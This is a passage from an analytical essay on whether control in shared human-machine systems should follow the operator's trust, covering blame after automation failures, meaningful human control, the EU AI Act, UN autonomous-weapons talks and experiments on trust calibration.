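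Being able to do a task is also different from being able to judge who should do it. A passenger who has never driven can tell that a taxi driver is drunk, and an excellent driver can be wrong about when lane-keeping software will fail. Driving skill therefore matters most to how much of the steering someone should do. Someone with the authority to change who steers needs to judge well when the person or the machine will do better. Operators can do this if their trust is calibrated and they know their own limits. Being accountable doesn't give them that judgement, although it may give them a reason to acquire it.

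### Whom people blame

Researchers have gathered evidence for the argument's second premise, which is a claim about what people do. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame a human who had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

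One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported the cause as human error. The managers who had put off repairs and the designers of the control room got much less attention.

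Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

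Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver's job was to watch the road and take over, but video showed the driver looking down before the impact. Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

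The cases support the premise that operators take blame for failures they share with designers and managers. They support the remedy much less, because the operators in all three already had some authority to take control from the machine. The operators at Three Mile Island used it to switch off pumps that would have helped. Elish says they lacked both the authority and the information to put things right, but the missing information explains why they made things worse. The Air France pilots suddenly had full control of an aircraft in trouble, after careers spent largely monitoring automation. The Uber driver could have braked at any time, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. More say over who was in control would have done little for any of them without better information, practice or working conditions.

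Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The blame went to its software and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months looking into the cause.

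Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested the pattern in experiments. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a backup driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on a 100-point scale. The researchers combined the two ratings because they hardly differed, and the machine's score included ratings of the company that made the car.

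When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. For example, if the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, human and machine drivers got about the same ratings. But when the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so that both were at fault, the 786 participants in the first study blamed humans about 17 points more than machines.

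Participants blamed the machine less when it had a human partner. A machine as main driver received a blame score of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human, although it had made the same mistake. In a second study, the scores were 76 for a fully autonomous car, 60 for a machine driving with a human backup, and 49 for a machine acting as backup to a human. Participants rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the gap. The gap disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

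These were short written stories, and their readers were not jurors who had heard weeks of evidence. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants to correct unfair blame by giving operators more authority. People blame the machine less when a human could have stepped in. An operator who gains authority over the division of control could have stepped in more often, and so may get more blame along with more control. That is fair to operators who can use the authority well, but it leaves those with too little time or information to do so worse off.

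### How much of the outcome the operator causes

Blame depends on what observers think. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020) proposed a way to calculate how much an operator actually contributes to what a human and a machine do together. They call it the responsibility quantification model, and it uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

operator's share = H(Z | M) / H(Z)

Z is the action the human and machine end up taking, and H(Z) is how uncertain that action is beforehand. M is everything the machine contributed, such as its readings and recommendations, and H(Z | M) is the uncertainty that remains once M is known. If the operator always follows the machine, M fully predicts the action, so the operator's share is 0. If knowing M doesn't help predict the action, the share is 1.

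Suppose an inspector and a machine sort parts into sound and faulty, half the parts are faulty, and the inspector decides what happens to each one. If the inspector overrules the machine in 10% of cases, spread evenly over both kinds of recommendation, the inspector's share is 47%. If the inspector overrules it in only 1% of cases, the share is 8%.

The share shrinks as the machine gets better, even if the inspector stays exactly the same. Suppose the inspector judges 80% of parts correctly, and the two make their mistakes independently. If the machine is right only 70% of the time, the inspector is more likely to be right when they disagree, and should go by their own judgement. The inspector's share is then 96%. If the machine is right 95% of the time, it is also right in 83% of the disagreements. The best policy for the inspector is to accept every recommendation, which brings their share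 down to 0. (Real inspectors are surer about some parts than others, so the fall would be more gradual.)

Authority therefore doesn't guarantee influence, since this inspector has the final say on every part and, acting sensibly, changes nothing. A manager could raise the inspector's share by ordering them to overrule the machine more often, but more faulty parts would get through. Tossing a coin for each part would raise the share to 100%. In later laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that people who were worse at a task than their automated aid relied on it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was best.

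The measure isn't enough for the accountability argument. It averages over many cases, so it can't establish who caused a particular accident, and it doesn't count a decision not to intervene. A captain who rightly keeps the autopilot on for a whole flight has a share near 0, but still decided who should fly and could have decided otherwise at any point. If it's fair to hold the captain responsible, it's because the captain had a real choice.

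### Deciding and being measured

An operator who flips a switch chooses to change who is in control, but a system that infers trust makes that change without the operator choosing it. This is the weakest point in the accountability argument for allocating control by trust.

Suppose someone driving a warehouse robot from a remote desk gets tired late in the shift and stops correcting its path. The software treats the lack of corrections as a sign of trust and raises the machine's share of control from 0.5 to 0.8, and the robot hits a worker. At the inquiry, the manufacturer produces a log in which the operator's estimated trust rises just before the accident. The operator did not choose the change and may not have known about it, but the log makes it look as though they approved it. The rule was meant to match control to responsibility, but it reduced the operator's control and produced evidence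 against them.

A defender can reply that the operator agreed to the rule in advance, and that a captain who tells the co-pilot when to take over is still in command. The reply works if the operator understands the rule, can see the estimate, and is free to change the rule or turn it off. The operator then answers for choosing a reasonable rule, much as the captain answers for choosing when to delegate. The reply is much weaker if an employer chose the rule and the operator learned about it in a training video. It is weaker still for a design like that of Saeidi and colleagues, where the operator's actual attitude may hardly affect the estimate.

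The distinction between veto and licence matters for accountability too. When the software infers distrust and reduces the machine's share of control, the operator gains control over something they already answer for. That narrows the gap between authority and responsibility, as long as the operator is able and ready to take over. The gap widens when the software infers trust and increases the machine's share, because the operator loses control but still answers for the outcome. Accountability therefore gives some support to an inferred veto and counts against an inferred licence, though not against a licence that the operator gives deliberately.

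Even an inferred veto can go wrong. If trust falls sharply because the machine is performing badly, the rule returns control at the hardest moment, possibly to someone who hasn't touched the controls for an hour. The Air France pilots got control back in roughly this way. The handover check in the motorway car is a better model, because the car keeps control until the driver has shown they are ready.

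### Moving the liability

Lawmakers could also remedy the unfairness in the first premise by making operators answer for less, and manufacturers or employers for more, instead of giving operators more authority. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for this by giving the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, though they can lose that immunity by ignoring a request to take over.

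Elish and Hwang recommend extending liability to the people who design the software and its controls, because those designers decide what an operator can see and do. They report that plaintiffs very rarely win against the makers of autopilots. In one case, the court accepted a warning in the manual as enough protection against a switch that the crew could turn off by accident. American certification rules assume that a pilot will respond within three seconds of recognising an autopilot malfunction in cruise, and within one second on approach. Elish and Hwang know of no studies that support those figures. If makers had to pay when a pilot needed five seconds, they would have a reason to find out how long pilots take.

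Juries may be slow to make this shift. Awad and colleagues expect them to put too little blame on machines that share control with people, and suggest that national regulation may have to correct for this. Woods and Sarter warn that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" doesn't improve safety, because accidents like these have many contributors. But their warning is about learning from accidents, and courts still have to decide who pays for them.

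Shared control makes that decision harder. If liability is to follow control, the court has to establish who had control at the moment of the crash. With traded control, it can usually look up the time of the last handover. But the shares in blended control may have changed several times in the preceding minute, so the court would need a detailed record of the estimate and the rule, which the manufacturer would probably hold.

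Operators also keep some accountability no matter who must pay damages. A surgeon whose hospital pays the compensation can still lose their licence, and a driver with full immunity still has to live with having been in the car during the accident. Such operators therefore keep some claim to a say in who is in control. An operator with nothing to lose might also take less care, so lawmakers who relieve operators of blame for the machine's mistakes have good reason to keep them liable for their own.

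By this argument, the operator should decide how to divide the work only because the operator usually answers for the outcome. If someone else were liable, the right to decide would pass to them. A manufacturer that had to pay for every crash could use the same argument to stop drivers from taking the wheel whenever its software drives better than they do, even if they don't trust it.

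## Whether meaningful human control requires the operator's endorsement

The third argument for trust-based allocation is that human control means little if the person who supposedly has it never accepted the arrangement. The argument draws on the idea of *meaningful human control*, a phrase campaigners against autonomous weapons use to demand that a human be in control when a machine kills. They want more than someone to hold liable, since a manufacturer can pay for a crash that nobody could have prevented. Engineers and philosophers have since applied the phrase to cars, surgical robots and hiring software.

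### The person who only presses the button

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces the idea to the debate on autonomous weapons and to a 2013 paper by Article 36, a British campaign group. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any sense worth protecting.

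The second premise is the useful one here, because it implies that a person can be present, and even cause the shot, without being in control, though it doesn't specify what is missing. Roff and Moyes admit that "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to agree on a definition. The elements they list are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time to act and intervene, and accountability, but not trust. They mention people's attitudes towards a system only as one influence on how much confidence people place in information, and warn that overconfidence can bias their judgement.

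### Tracking and tracing

The most influential definition of meaningful human control, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), comes from the philosophy of free will. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour lies injured in the street fails the first condition, because they see the reason to help but can't act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed into acting fails the second.

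For machines, the first test becomes the *tracking* condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, so that its behaviour would be different if those reasons were. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference between tracking something and merely getting it right with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The software did very well, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would therefore have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

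The second test becomes the *tracing* condition. Among the people who design, deploy or use the system, at least one must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

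Neither condition requires the machine to do good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, which is why the commander is guilty. This sort of control is meant to avoid what Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened.

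A weapon can be outside meaningful human control even when everybody means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility for its use but overestimates what it can do. Meaningful human control is missing because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

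### Responsibility that matches ability

An engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" straight from that description. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, break the two conditions down into four properties that designers can work on:

1. The system has an explicit domain in which it can and ought to operate, and it stays inside. (A hammer can serve as a weapon, but it ought to drive nails.)
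2. The people and the software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. A car is in trouble if the driver thinks the software is steering and the software assigns the steering to the driver.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to decisions by people who know they are responsible.

Trust appears under the second property, as one of many things the shared picture can include. A car might therefore need an estimate of how far its driver trusts it, but it wouldn't have to transfer control according to that estimate. It could just as well use the estimate to decide when to show a warning.

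The third property has more to do with who should be in control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the ordering of responsibility, authority and ability that Flemisch and colleagues proposed for human-machine systems, and argue that it also holds for complex systems of people and AI. They define ability to include tools and time as well as skill. A driver can't steer a car that has no steering wheel, and can do little if the car gives a warning only at the last second.

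They also insist that final authority isn't enough. One of their two running examples is a company that uses software to score video interviews with job applicants. If the hiring manager may overrule any score but has four hours to approve the results for 300 applicants, that leaves 48 seconds for each. The manager would have complete authority over who gets the job but hardly any ability to use it, and would be a convenient person to blame if the software turned out to discriminate.

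A manager with 48 seconds per applicant cannot judge the scores, whether or not they trust the software. Giving the software less weight in the decision when the manager grows suspicious would help only if the manager also got more time, or perhaps access to the interviews.

Trust can even create a mismatch between ability and authority. Drivers who rely on a car lose track of the road and, over the years, some of their skill, while their authority to take the wheel stays the same. If the car treats their calm as a sign of trust and takes over more of the steering, they get even less practice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend shared control as a way to keep ability and authority in balance, which supports blending. But when a driver is losing skill without noticing, a share of control based on ability and one based on trust will move in opposite directions.

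The fourth property, that an investigator should be able to trace any outcome to the human decisions that led to it, creates a different problem for inferred trust. The tired warehouse operator made no decision when the robot's share of control rose, so the investigator must trace the outcome to whoever chose the rule. The property can still hold, but only if that person knew they would be accountable for the rule's effects.

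### The argument from endorsement

An argument from these conditions to trust-based allocation needs five steps:

1. A machine is under meaningful human control only if some person understands it and understands that they answer for it.
2. That person must also endorse how the machine acts, since otherwise it acts on somebody else's reasons.
3. An operator who has to rely on a machine they distrust has not endorsed it.
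4. The operator's control is therefore human in name only.
5. To keep control real, the machine's share should follow the operator's trust.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend the first step at length and hold the second in part. They write that a system's actions must be traceable to "understanding and endorsing by some human person", and they compare a system that lacks this to a person acting under psychological manipulation. Yet both clauses of their formal tracing condition concern understanding. The word "endorsing" comes from the free-will theory, which requires agents to take ownership of the process behind their actions. Even there, ownership mostly means seeing what one's decisions do and that others may object. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, whether or not they approve of deciding that way.

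The last three steps are a reconstruction that goes beyond what either group of researchers argues, so a defender of trust-based allocation has to supply the reasons for them.

The best reason to require the operator's endorsement comes from cases of compulsion. Suppose a remote operator's employer requires the warehouse robots to run at a machine share of 0.8. The operator has seen them cut corners near the loading bay, has complained, and has heard that anyone who lowers the setting will lose their job. So the operator keeps pressing "confirm". This operator knows more than the one at the fire button but has about as little control. Calling the robots human-controlled because a human confirms each run seems misleading.

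But this shows only that the *operator* isn't in control, and somebody else may be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known example in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot all of them if he refuses. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, they trace responsibility to the captain, who set up the choice. By the same reasoning, responsibility for the warehouse robots traces to the manager who fixed the share at 0.8. If the manager understands the robots and accepts the blame for them, the tracing condition is satisfied without the operator. Step 4 is therefore false, even though the operator has been wronged.

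Step 3 has a separate problem, because people can endorse an arrangement without trusting the machine. A nurse may think that an infusion pump's alarm is usually wrong and still accept that the alarm should stop the drip, because a needless stop wastes a minute and a missed overdose can kill. A driver, on the other hand, may trust a lorry's software completely but object to the whole scheme because it will put other drivers out of work. A rule that assigned control according to trust would take control away from the pump and give more to the lorry's software, contrary to what the nurse and the driver endorse.

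### Endorsement from further away

If the manager's acceptance can count, a designer's, a general's or a regulator's might too. Scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about how far from the attack the person in control may be. Peter Asaro and others want a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks it can be enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone close by, but they don't think existing procedures guarantee it, because a commander may follow every procedure without understanding the weapon.

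Calvert also counts designers, regulators and society among those who can control an automated car, by changing how it works or the rules it follows. Some of them have a better claim to control than the operator. A car that tracked each driver's own view of the speed limit would be dangerous, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it should follow society's traffic rules instead.

Distance also changes what a person endorses. Calvert describes a distinction by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini between three kinds of autonomy. In boxed autonomy, a person limits where and how a weapon may operate and then leaves it alone. In denied autonomy, a person controls every critical event. In supervised autonomy, people watch throughout and step in when needed. With a boxed system, the person endorses the limits they set. If their attitude changes half an hour later, the machine's share of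 control doesn't have to change, unless they have learned something that would have made them set different limits.

The operator's endorsement is thus one way to satisfy the tracing condition, but seldom the only one. It matters most when nobody upstream of the operator will take responsibility for the result, as when a vendor disclaims liability, a manager has never seen the robots move, and only the operator knows about the loading bay. If the operator also refuses, nobody is left to satisfy the condition. Reducing the machine's share of control doesn't solve this, because somebody must accept responsibility for the machine before it runs at all.

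### Trust without understanding, and distrust without reasons

High trust can cause an operator to fail the tracing condition. The overestimating commander, for example, trusts the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, but fails the condition because that trust rests on a mistake. A trust-based rule that works as a licence would give this commander's weapon more independence. It would treat a commander who has read the test reports the same as one who has only watched the sales video, if both rate their trust at 90 out of 100.

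An operator who distrusts a machine for good reason may be the kind of person tracing requires. An operator who knows that a robot's camera fails in low sun understands its limits better than a satisfied colleague does. Distrust is compatible with meaningful control as long as the operator can act on it, such as by keeping the robot indoors after four o'clock.

The tracking condition raises a separate difficulty, because it concerns reasons and trust is an attitude. Suppose an operator's trust drops and the robot's share of control falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The operator may have noticed children near the loading bay, or may have slept badly or read about an accident involving another company's robot. The robot does the same thing in each case. It responds to distrust roughly as the wolf-detecting software responded to snow, and distrust would slow the work even if there were no children. The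 robot may also do the wrong thing when there are children, because it should then stop, and the rule only gives the operator more control over the steering.

A defender can answer that no system tracks reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold of reliability, and don't rule out machine learning just because it works with probabilities. If operators' trust usually fell when they had a good reason, a rule that followed trust might meet the tracking condition. So the condition doesn't exclude trust as a signal, but it makes the signal's value depend on how often there is a reason behind it, and analysing the word "control" can't settle that.

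### The relational reply

Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, offer a better defence. They consider tracking and tracing important but too high-level to address the moment-to-moment interaction between a person and a machine. They also dispute researchers' usual view of operators as information processors who will trust a machine correctly once they get the right facts at the right time. They argue that people in complicated jobs often have to decide without all the facts, and that too much information can tire them until they offload both the work and the feeling of responsibility for it onto the machine.

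On their relational view, trust also depends on how the machine responds to what a person wants, intends and thinks at the time. They call this *responsivity* and are developing a way to score it under five headings: whether the machine has the resources for its task, anticipates the person's needs, makes the division of work clear, understands its surroundings, and puts shared goals first.

This gives an operator's distrust a role that tracking and tracing leave out. A robot that detects the operator's hesitation could slow down, show its planned route, and ask what is wrong. The answer "children by the loading bay" would give the system a reason it can track, while "nothing, carry on" would record a decision that an investigator can find later. Either answer is better than an unexplained change in the share of control, and the software does not have to infer why trust fell.

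However, the relational view doesn't support deferring to the operator in general. Chiou and Lee want the machine to put the commander's goals ahead of the operator's when the two conflict. An operator who distrusts a machine because it follows the commander's plan would get an explanation but no extra control. The scoring system is also unproven, because the researchers still had to test the scores on people using machines. They had started with 15 items from their own expertise, then searched the literature for support and picked out 315 highly relevant articles from 2,981 titles.

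### What the rules require

Lawmakers and diplomats have had to specify what human control involves while philosophers still disagree about it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring software. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The Act exempts military systems and largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, so Article 14 won't directly govern most of the vehicles for which engineers have designed shared control.

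The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. There is no equivalent treaty. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and their group of experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's presentation. The report contains elements for a future agreement but leaves open whether that agreement should be binding.

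The convention's review conference in Geneva didn't settle it either. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules, but any one state can block a decision, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

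The clearest indication of what such an instrument might require of operators is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), a draft that the experts had provisionally agreed almost a year earlier. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" under a responsible chain of command. That wording is still open to interpretation. In a statement recorded in another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood that the experts' references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

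The EU article, the US directive and the UN draft all require people to understand the system. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to understand its capacities and limitations. The directive requires training that teaches commanders and operators how a weapon's autonomy works in realistic conditions, and the draft calls for training and understandable interfaces. These requirements are close to the first half of the tracing condition. The second half appears in the UN draft, under which responsibility remains with states and individuals because nobody can transfer it to a machine.

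When these rules address trust, they mostly treat it as a hazard. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces, and under the UN draft, states should prevent or reduce it. Neither has a matching provision on relying on a machine too little. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly ties meaningful control to testing and to weapons that are predictable and reliable in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). These are all facts about the weapon, and an operator could be wrong about all of them.

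Operators who distrust a machine do get a way to stop it. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to decline to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it. The US directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the UN draft asks that weapons either have a means of timely deactivation or destroy or disable themselves. An overseer under Article 14 can act on distrust without first proving that it's justified. But the article covers what the system must make possible, and doesn't by itself protect the warehouse operator whose boss threatens dismissal. A separate duty in the Act, to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, comes closer to protecting that operator and to meeting the third property of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues.

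None of the three rules makes the operator's trust, or even endorsement, a condition of lawful use. A soldier who thinks a weapon is unreliable can meet every requirement for human judgement while operating it under orders, as long as the soldier understands it and the chain of command answers for it. On this point the rules are consistent with the broad reading of tracing, in which someone other than the operator can give the endorsement.

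A trust-based licence could also conflict with the UN draft's clause that states should ensure a weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. The limits the draft recommends include the number of engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously. If software inferred trust from an operator's silence and raised that number from two to five, the weapon would have changed its own limits while the human did nothing. If a commander ordered the increase, it would comply with the clause even if the operator didn't trust the weapon.

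## The objection that operators' trust is often mistaken

The main objection to trust-based allocation is that control should go to the human or the machine, whichever will do better in the situation at hand, and the operator's trust is a poor guide to which one will. The arguments from acceptance, accountability and endorsement are all about the operator, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a partly automated car wants it steered by whichever of the two is less likely to hit her.

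Operators' trust depends partly on the machine's competence. People who saw Muir and Moray's pump make mistakes trusted it less. But trust also depends on temperament, first impressions, recent failures and how well the operator is doing at the task. A defender of trust-based control therefore has to show that trust reflects the machine's competence closely enough for the method to work better than simpler arrangements, such as leaving the operator in charge the whole time.

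### How often trust has to be right

Suppose a remotely driven robot crosses a site where 70% of the stretches are open and 30% are cluttered. On open stretches, the robot fails 1% of the time when the software drives and 3% when the operator drives. On cluttered stretches, it fails 12% of the time with the software and 6% with the operator.

| Who drives | Failures in the open | Failures in clutter | All failures |
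|---|---|---|---|
| Software everywhere | 0.7 × 1% | 0.3 × 12% | 4.3% |
| Operator everywhere | 0.7 × 3% | 0.3 × 6% | 3.9% |
| The better driver each time | 0.7 × 1% | 0.3 × 6% | 2.5% |
| The worse driver each time | 0.7 × 3% | 0.3 × 12% | 5.7% |

Now let trust decide who drives, and let q be the probability that it picks the better driver on any given stretch. The failure rate is

2.5 + 3.2(1 − q) per cent

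where 3.2 is the gap between always picking the better driver and always picking the worse one. Trust-based allocation beats manual driving only if q is above about 0.56. Tossing a coin would give 4.1%, and trust that was always wrong would give 5.7%.

The threshold of 0.56 applies only if trust is equally accurate on both kinds of ground. An operator who always trusts the software is right on 70% of stretches, which is above the threshold, yet the robot fails more often than if she drove it herself. This is because all her mistakes fall in the clutter, where a mistake raises the chance of failure the most.

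It helps to separate the two kinds of ground. Let p_open and p_clutter be the chances that the operator trusts the software enough to let it drive on each. The failure rate is then

3.9 − 1.4 × p_open + 1.8 × p_clutter per cent

Letting the software drive avoids 2 failures per 100 stretches in the open, which is 70% of the ground, but adds 6 per 100 in clutter, which is the other 30%. If the operator's trust is the same everywhere, the software therefore adds more failures than it avoids, whether trust is high or low. Control based on trust leads to fewer failures than manual driving only if the operator is more than about 1.3 times as likely to trust the software in the open as in clutter. The average level of trust therefore matters much less than whether trust changes with the ground.

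The software may also misread the operator's trust. If the operator trusts the better driver 70% of the time, the failure rate is about 3.5%. If the software then reads that trust correctly only 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the operator's, the better driver gets control 62% of the time. This raises the failure rate to 3.7% and removes more than half of the advantage over manual driving.

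### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had already guided them badly. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. On some trips it went into the wrong room and circled twice. On others it stopped, and an experimenter told the volunteer it had broken down.

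While the volunteers sat behind the closed door, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. They opened the door and saw the robot, lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. Robinette said that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

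The researchers had expected the opposite, because people in their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. They suggest that under time pressure the robot became an authority figure. If so, the volunteers may have relied on the robot without thinking highly of its abilities. A system that infers trust from compliance would still have registered high trust in a robot with a bad record, and a licence would have given that robot more control during a fire.

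People also rely on automation when a task gets hard, which is often when the automation gets worse. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people follow automated advice, recounts Wickens and Dixon's comparison of this to someone in the water clinging to a concrete life preserver. People may defer to an aid on a difficult judgement even when they would do better alone. But difficulty can also make people trust an aid less, because the aid makes more visible errors on hard cases.

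Clutter might make the robot's operator either want help or grow wary. If the operator wants help, so that p_open is 0.5 and p_clutter is 0.8, the robot fails on 4.6% of stretches, which is worse than letting the software drive everywhere. If the operator grows wary, and the two figures are reversed, it fails on 3.7%. A designer who knows only how difficult the ground is can't tell which way the operator will respond.

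### One visible mistake

The best-known evidence of undertrust comes from Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma judged, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless someone had explained why it might make a mistake.

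One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* calls this a "perfect automation" schema and says it often leads people to underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid. They may consider a machine faulty if it spots the soldier nine times out of ten, even though they would think a colleague with the same record had good eyes.

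According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies of people working with alarm systems find that they do more of the task by hand than they should. The person and the system together have often been worse at telling hazards from harmless cases than the system alone. Lee and Moray's participants seemed to compare their trust with their self-confidence, and a rule that did the same could also give people too much of the task.

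In the robot example, undertrust does less harm than misplaced trust. An operator who never trusts the software gets the manual failure rate of 3.9%, whereas trusting it in the wrong places can raise the rate to as much as 5.7%. Undertrust could be the worse mistake if the machine is much better than its operator.

### What trust follows instead

Mistaken trust would matter less if experience corrected it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested whether it does in an online experiment with 80 people. Participants judged whether a picture contained more orange or more blue when the split was only 51 to 49. They gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50%, no better than chance, to 100% for half of the participants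 and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

Participants rated their trust every ten pictures, and in both groups the ratings stayed flat. Their behaviour followed the aid's performance somewhat better. When the aid disagreed with them, they became a little more likely to switch to its answer as it improved, and a little less likely as it got worse. The two trends differed clearly, but each was only two or three percentage points per block of 50 pictures, and neither was statistically significant alone. This counts more against designs that ask operators how far they trust the machine than against designs that watch what operators do.

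These participants never learned which answers were right. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a similar experiment with another 80 people and revealed the correct answer after every picture. Trust still didn't follow reliability. The group whose aid started out reliable and got worse trusted it more throughout than the group whose aid improved. By the end, people whose aid was no better than chance reported more trust, on average, than people whose aid was always right. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, without feedback, trust had fallen in both groups, even though one group's aid was improving.

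The robot example works only if trust changes with the robot's reliability, but these experiments were a severe test of whether it does. The participants were online workers earning a few dollars, the pictures were very hard to judge, and each change in reliability meant only five more or fewer errors in 50 pictures. A robot that drops a glass gives its operator much clearer evidence. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), 222 people watched videos of a robot arm clearing a table, and their trust rose after its successes and fell after its failures. Operators may therefore notice a crash but miss a sensor that is slowly getting dirty.

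Even when trust responds to failures, it also depends on the order of events. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures left trust far lower than late ones did. In their own data, a failure reduced trust more when trust was high. Either effect means that an operator can come to trust two robots differently even if both have had the same number of successes and failures.

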